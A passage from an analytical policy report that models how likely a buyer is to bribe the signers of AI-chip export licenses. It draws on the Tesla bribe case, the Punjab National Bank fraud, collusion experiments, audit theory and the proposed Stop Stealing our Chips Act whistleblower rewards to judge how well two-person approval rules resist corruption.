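The buyer's harder problem is approach risk. Suppose each person who receives an offer accepts it with chance *a* and reports it with chance *r*. Anyone else refuses and tells nobody, so the buyer can move on to another person. Silent refusals therefore drop out of the calculation, and the chance that an acceptance comes before a report is:

*a* ÷ (*a* + *r*)

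The buyer has to succeed twice to find two people, so the chance is that figure squared. Nobody has measured *a* or *r* for people who can sign licenses, and all the values in the table are assumptions.

| Chance of accepting | Chance of reporting | One recruit before any report | Two recruits before any report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 9% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 50% | 2% | 0.04% |
| 5% | 10% | 33% | 11% |
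| 5% | 50% | 9% | 0.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 67% | 44% |
| 20% | 50% | 29% | 8% |

A larger bribe helps the buyer only if it makes people more likely to accept. If it raised each person's chance of accepting from 5 to 20 percent while half of those approached still reported the offer, the chance of finding two willing signers before anyone reported it would rise tenfold, from 0.8 to 8 percent. But a very large offer may frighten people into reporting it.

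The table also shows that a two-person rule gets most of its strength from staff reporting offers. With a 5 percent chance of acceptance, raising the reporting rate from 10 to 50 percent cuts the chance of finding one recruit to about a quarter of what it was, and the chance of finding two to about a thirteenth. A regulator therefore gains much more from persuading its staff to report offers if it requires two signers than if it requires one.

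The formula assumes that the buyer never runs out of people to approach, so it overstates the buyer's chances. If any two signers could approve a license, the 11 percent in the table would fall to about 9 percent with 20 signers and to 1.2 percent with four. If two particular people had to sign, both would accept only 0.25 percent of the time, whatever the reporting rate.

### The Tesla offer and the cost of failure

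In August 2020 the FBI arrested Egor Kriuchkov, a Russian citizen who had offered an employee of Tesla's Nevada factory $1 million to put malicious software on the company's network. The employee had reported the offer to Tesla, which told the FBI. According to the FBI's complaint, Kriuchkov's group planned to steal data and demand a ransom, and he said another company had paid more than $4 million. If the group expected as much from Tesla, the bribe was about a quarter of the ransom, a larger share than any insider in the earlier cases is known to have received.

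The public knows about this case only because the employee reported the offer, so we can't tell from it how often people do. It is better evidence of what happens to the person making the offer when it fails. Kriuchkov pleaded guilty in March 2021. Two months later, a judge sentenced him to the roughly nine months he had already spent in custody and ordered him to pay Tesla less than $15,000. His associates abroad faced much lighter consequences.

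An attempt with little chance of success may still be worth making if failure is that cheap. If the buyer pays only when both signers deliver, an attempt pays on average when:

chance of success × (prize − bribes) > chance of failure × cost of exposure

A buyer who paid $30 million in bribes for a $630 million prize would net $600 million if the attempt succeeded. At the 0.8 percent chance of success in the table, an attempt would be worthwhile if exposure would cost the buyer less than about $5 million. At 11 percent, that threshold would be $75 million. Limit-removing firmware for 100,000 chips, worth $5.0 billion a year, would raise the $5 million threshold to $41 million.

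A large company with American customers would lose far more than $5 million if it were caught attempting the bribe. It could lose its suppliers, its bank and its access to lawful chips. A foreign government caught doing the same might face only an embarrassing news story and the loss of an intermediary whom it could disown. So the two-person rule would probably deter companies better than states.

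A buyer who failed might also try again. At an 11 percent chance each time, six independent attempts would give slightly better than even odds of success. At 0.8 percent, reaching similar odds would take 84 attempts. Later attempts at the same office would not be independent, because one report would alert everyone there. Investigators would probably review recent approvals and might find the first recruit while the buyer was still looking for a second.

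The report might not become public at once. An employee who appears to accept may be working with the police, as the Tesla employee did with the FBI. A buyer can't tell this person from a real recruit and may pay an advance to both.

### Signers who know each other

Squaring the chance of recruiting one signer gives the chance of recruiting two only if the signers decide independently, and colleagues may not. A corrupt signer may know which coworker has debts or resents the employer, and a coworker may hesitate to report a friend. Suppose each colleague the first recruit approached had a 30 percent chance of accepting and a 20 percent chance of reporting the offer. If the recruit kept approaching colleagues until one accepted or reported it, the recruit would succeed 60 percent of the time. If half of all strangers would report the buyer's first offer, the overall chance of recruiting two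 signers would then be 5.5 percent, instead of the 0.8 percent that squaring gives.

Family and friendship can strengthen the link between two signers. The three accomplices of John Walker, who sold the Navy's cipher keys, were his brother, his son and a close Navy friend.

Weisel and Shalvi (2015), in *The Collaborative Roots of Corruption*, found that two people may lie more readily together than one person does alone. One participant rolled a die in private and reported the number. A second participant saw that report, then did the same. If the reported numbers matched, each participant received that amount in euros (€6 for a pair of sixes). Honest pairs would have matched about 17 percent of the time, but the participants reported matches about 82 percent of the time. This was 48 percent more often than people who rolled twice and reported alone.

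These pairs didn't have to agree to anything aloud. The first person could report a six, and the second could understand why. Two signers have a similar opportunity to cooperate without discussing it if their office lets the first approver see who will check a request and lets the checker see who sent it to them.

Schickora (2011) tested dual approval more directly in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*. "Four eyes" is another name for the two-person rule. A participant playing a company could send money to one playing a public official, who could then make a decision that helped the company at other people's expense. In some sessions the official was one person, and in others two people had to decide together. The pairs behaved more corruptly than the individuals, possibly because discussion lets the person who wants the money persuade the one who has doubts.

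These results weigh against the idea that a second person automatically makes an office more honest, but they are weaker evidence about people guarding valuable keys. The participants risked a few euros, could not go to prison, and could not earn a reward by reporting their partners. An engineer with $5 million in pay and stock to lose has much more reason to refuse a bribe and to worry about what a partner will tell investigators.

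Rotating staff can weaken such partnerships. In *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy*, Abbink (2004) compared fixed pairs of companies and officials with pairs that changed every round. Bribes fell by roughly half when the pairs changed, and harmful decisions fell by about two-thirds. Players in the experiment could not enforce corrupt promises, so they relied on having dealt with each other before.

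A licensing office could apply this to signers by choosing the second approver at random for each request. If two of 20 signers were corrupt and one of them submitted an unlawful request, it would go to the other only one time in 19, or about 5 percent of the time, and otherwise to an honest colleague. The office would also have to stop the first signer from withdrawing and resubmitting a request until it reached the corrupt colleague, for instance by having someone else review every withdrawn request.

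The office could look for signs of collusion in its own records. Suppose second approvers normally rejected 2 percent of requests. The chance of a given pair approving 500 in a row by luck would then be about 0.004 percent. There might be an innocent explanation for such a streak, such as a pair that handled only routine renewals, but an auditor could start by checking that pair.

Signers from separate organizations would have fewer ties to each other. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action when a system for monitoring AI chips can also be used to punish violations. They are concerned about abuse of power, but separating the signers in this way would also make a bribe harder to arrange. They also warn that it is unclear how well whistleblower programs work, because that depends on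 the number of accomplices and their loyalty to each other. Two signers would be the smallest possible conspiracy of insiders, and if they are friends, they may be very loyal to each other.

### What theories of collusion recommend

Economists have long studied supervisors who take bribes from the workers they oversee. Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986) describes an employer, a worker and a supervisor. The supervisor sometimes obtains proof of how productive the worker is, and can hide this proof but not invent it. If hiding it benefits the worker, the two can share the gain. The employer can prevent this by paying the supervisor at least as much to reveal the proof as the worker would pay to hide it. Because this is expensive, the employer also changes the worker's contract to reduce the gain from hiding proof.

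The second signer is in the supervisor's position and can report the buyer or share the gain. With a reward of *R* for reporting an offer, the earlier formula for the reservation bribe becomes:

*B* ≥ (*pL* + *R*) ÷ (1 − *p*)

With a $15 million loss and a 50 percent chance of detection, a $150 million reward would raise each signer's price to $315 million. Two signers would then cost $630 million, the whole prize. Few legislatures would promise an official that much for refusing to commit a crime, even though the government would pay only when someone reported an offer.

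Tirole's other remedy looks cheaper. If separate keys halved the number of chips that one pair of signers could license, the prize would fall to $315 million and the necessary reward to about $71 million. If the prize were $30 million or less, the signers would need no reward, because the two bribes would already cost $30 million.

Tirole's model assumes that the worker and supervisor keep their secret agreement as if a court could enforce it. A buyer and two signers would have no such court, so the signers might fear that the buyer would never pay, and the buyer might fear that they would take the money and not sign. The assumption is useful for designing a rule that can withstand determined colluders, but it makes collusion look easier than it probably would be.

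Kofman and Lawarrée (1993) added an outside check in *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency*. The employer in their model can use an internal auditor, who may collude with the manager, or an external auditor, who costs more but is honest. Occasional, unpredictable external audits can be enough to discourage collusion if the manager and internal auditor face a penalty when an audit contradicts them.

Random audits would work well against corrupt chip licenses because a buyer needs so many of them. Suppose an outside auditor examined one license in 1,000 and recognized one in ten of the corrupt licenses it examined. If 10,000 smuggled chips needed new licenses every 6.4 days, the auditor would have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one corrupt license in the first round. After five rounds, or about a month, the chance would be 99 percent. An office serving a million lawful chips would need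 only about 1,000 audits per round.

The same random audit would almost certainly miss a single corrupt firmware release. A chipmaker signs far fewer releases than a regulator would sign licenses, so an outside auditor could examine every release. Where renewal is automatic, the auditor should also check the list of approved chips.

In *Making Corruption Harder*, Ortner and Chassang (2018) proposed making the briber uncertain about how large a bribe an insider would accept. Their example is a criminal who might bribe an investigator to destroy evidence. If the criminal knows how much the investigator earns, he can offer just enough. If the authorities pay investigators different amounts and keep the amounts secret, the criminal may offer too little or pay more than necessary. This can sometimes deter as much crime at a lower cost, although the benefit depends on how much the criminal and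 the investigator already hide from each other.

For chip licenses, the idea depends heavily on how much the buyer loses if an offer fails. Suppose a signature is worth $50 million to a buyer who would lose another $50 million if the signer refused and reported the offer. If the buyer knows the signer's price, only a price of at least $50 million will deter a bribe. If the price is secret, half the signers could have prices close to zero, as long as the other half's prices were spread in the right way up to $50 million. No offer would then be profitable on average, even though the average price would be only about $15 million.

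But if exposure cost the buyer only $1 million, the average price would have to be about $46 million, so keeping the signers' pay secret would save very little. Secret pay would therefore help against a company that feared exposure but not against a buyer hiding behind an intermediary. The pay would also be hard to keep secret in an office where colleagues talk about it.

### A second approver who does not check

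A buyer doesn't need to bribe the second signer if that person approves everything. Suppose the second approver signs a share *c* of requests without reading them. With one recruit, an unlawful license would get through with chance:

*a* ÷ (*a* + *r*) × *c*

If half of those approached would report the offer, the buyer has a 9 percent chance of finding the first recruit. If the second approver signs a fifth of requests unread, the chance of getting both signatures is 1.8 percent, more than twice the chance of bribing two people and at half the price. Bribing both would work better only if the second approver signed fewer than 9 percent of requests unread. The two-person rule can therefore be weaker than the earlier table suggests, even when almost everyone in the office is honest.

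An office can measure how often signers approve requests unread by mixing false requests with real ones. A signer who approved a fifth of requests unread would have an 11 percent chance of correctly rejecting ten false ones in a row. The false requests would have to look realistic, and the system would have to prevent an approved one from producing a working license.

The fraud at Punjab National Bank, a large state-owned bank in India, shows that requiring two people to approve a transaction can fail to prevent a large fraud. In February 2018 the bank disclosed about $1.8 billion of fraudulent transactions at a branch in Mumbai. Employees had issued guarantees that let companies linked to the jewelers Nirav Modi and Mehul Choksi borrow from other banks. The bank's messaging system required one person to enter each guarantee and another to approve it.

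Indian investigators accused Gokulnath Shetty, a deputy manager, and Manoj Kharat, a more junior employee. Modi and Choksi have denied wrongdoing. The fraud lasted about seven years, and Shetty stayed in the same post for most of that time. It came to light in January 2018, after he had retired, when his successors asked the companies for security they had not had to provide before. It is much less clear what the employees received than what the bank lost, so the case is little help in estimating the price of a bribe.

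It supports Abbink's finding about rotation, because new staff asked a question that people had avoided under the old arrangement. It also shows the danger of counting approvals without asking who controls the approvers, since a second signature adds almost no protection if a junior employee signs because a superior says so.

In a licensing office, the buyer would then need to bribe only the superior, and the junior might never learn of the bribe. The chance of success would return to 9 percent if half of those approached reported the offer, or 33 percent if a tenth did. A manager with $30 million to lose would want $30 million if the chance of detection were 50 percent. That is as much as two signers would cost together, but the buyer would have to find only one willing person.

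The second signer would need a different manager, and the first signer must have no control over the second's pay, promotion or dismissal. Changes to the list of approvers would also need two independent approvals. A small company might find this difficult, since everyone eventually reports to the same chief executive. An approver at the regulator would be more independent.

### Rewards for reporting

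The U.S. Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* would create a program at BIS to reward people who report export violations if their information leads to a fine. The Senate passed it by unanimous consent on 20 May 2026. WTFVote's tracking page, *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, lists the bill's latest status as "held at the desk," meaning that the House has received it but not acted. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved a similar bill by 43 votes to one in April, according to FastDemocracy's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*.

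The measure is not law as of early December 2026. In *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, Eastland named three bills that negotiators had agreed to attach to the annual defense bill, and this was not one of them. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Under the Senate's version, a whistleblower would receive 10 to 30 percent of what the government collected from the fine. The bill also covers attempts and conspiracies, so a signer who reported a bribe offer immediately could qualify even if the violation never succeeded. Foreign citizens could claim rewards too, and people could report anonymously through a lawyer, although BIS could require a name before paying.

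To qualify for a reward, a signer would have to give BIS new information, which could help a two-person rule. If a buyer approached two signers, the first to report might receive the whole reward and the second nothing, so each would have a reason to report before the other. If they reported together, they would split the money equally.

The size of the reward would depend almost entirely on whether the government could collect the fine. The maximum administrative penalty for 10,000 B300s is twice their value, or almost $1.4 billion. A whistleblower's share would be $138 million to $414 million. That is around or above $150 million, the bribe per signer at which bribing two signers would cost as much as a year's use of the chips. A signer who saw only a 1 percent chance of BIS collecting the fine would value the reward at $1.4 million to $4.1 million.

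The bill would offer the least certain reward for the most useful reports, those made before anyone ships or unlocks a chip. Such an early report may also lead to a much smaller fine, because BIS might have difficulty valuing the transaction. A whistleblower's share of the alternative maximum fine, about $374,000 per violation, would be $37,000 to $112,000.

A foreign buyer might never pay a fine. Grunewald (2025), in *A Whistleblower Incentive Program to Enforce U.S. Export Controls*, calls this the most serious concern about the program. Many violations involve small companies with no presence in the United States. BIS may need another government's help to penalize them, and some couldn't afford a fine that matched the offense. He argues that potential whistleblowers would then have little reason to come forward.

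He is more optimistic about companies with American assets or customers. The bill is modeled on a program at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that had awarded whistleblowers more than $2.2 billion by the time he wrote. In one case, the brokerage Merrill Lynch paid $415 million and three whistleblowers shared $83 million. But the SEC deals largely with companies that do business in American financial markets. BIS's penalties from 1996 had a median of only $13 million a year, adjusted for inflation. A whistleblower whose information led to a typical year's worth of penalties would receive $1.3 million to $3.9 million.

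The bill would also exclude some of the people whose reports matter most. Federal employees acting within the scope of their duties are ineligible, and that might include a licensing officer who reported a bribe offered for a license. A reward would matter more to such an officer than to a better-paid Nvidia engineer. People who learn of a violation while doing compliance work or internal audits for the violator are generally ineligible too. They could qualify if they needed to report to prevent significant financial harm, if the organization was obstructing an investigation, or if 120 days had passed since they told a supervisor or senior compliance officer.

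Protection from retaliation may matter more to a junior signer than the money. Under the bill, someone punished by their employer for reporting could sue for their old job, twice their lost pay and their legal costs. That would help an employee whose manager wanted a corrupt license approved. But a lawsuit can take years, and the employee would have to decide whether to report before knowing how it would end.

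Speed would also affect whether people reported. Grunewald notes that long delays have made other whistleblower programs less effective. BIS would have 60 days to decide whether a report was credible and, if so, open an investigation. *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026) says whistleblowers would receive updates every 30 days, but the text the Senate passed says every 90 days. Neither document sets a deadline for payment.

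Some rewards may already be available. The Justice Department runs a pilot program for employees who report corporate crime, including export violations, according to National Law Review's *Reporting Technology Import/Export Violations*, which quotes a lawyer whose firm represents whistleblowers. That program doesn't guarantee a signer a specific sum for reporting a bribe either.

A regulator could avoid the problem of uncollected fines by paying a fixed amount for each confirmed report. At $1 million per report and five confirmed reports a year, the annual cost would be $5 million. If the promise raised the reporting rate from 10 to 50 percent, it would cut the chance of finding two willing signers from 11 percent to 0.8 percent. Nobody knows whether $1 million would have that effect, but the payment would be certain, while the Senate bill offers a share of fines that BIS may never collect.

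A fixed reward would make false offers more profitable. Grunewald points out that staging a violation usually loses money when the reward is only a fraction of the fine an accomplice pays. That protection disappears if the regulator pays $1 million without collecting a fine, because a signer could ask a friend abroad to send a bribe offer and share the reward. The regulator could withhold most of the money until investigators had traced the offer to a real buyer, but a longer wait would make the reward seem less certain to an honest signer.
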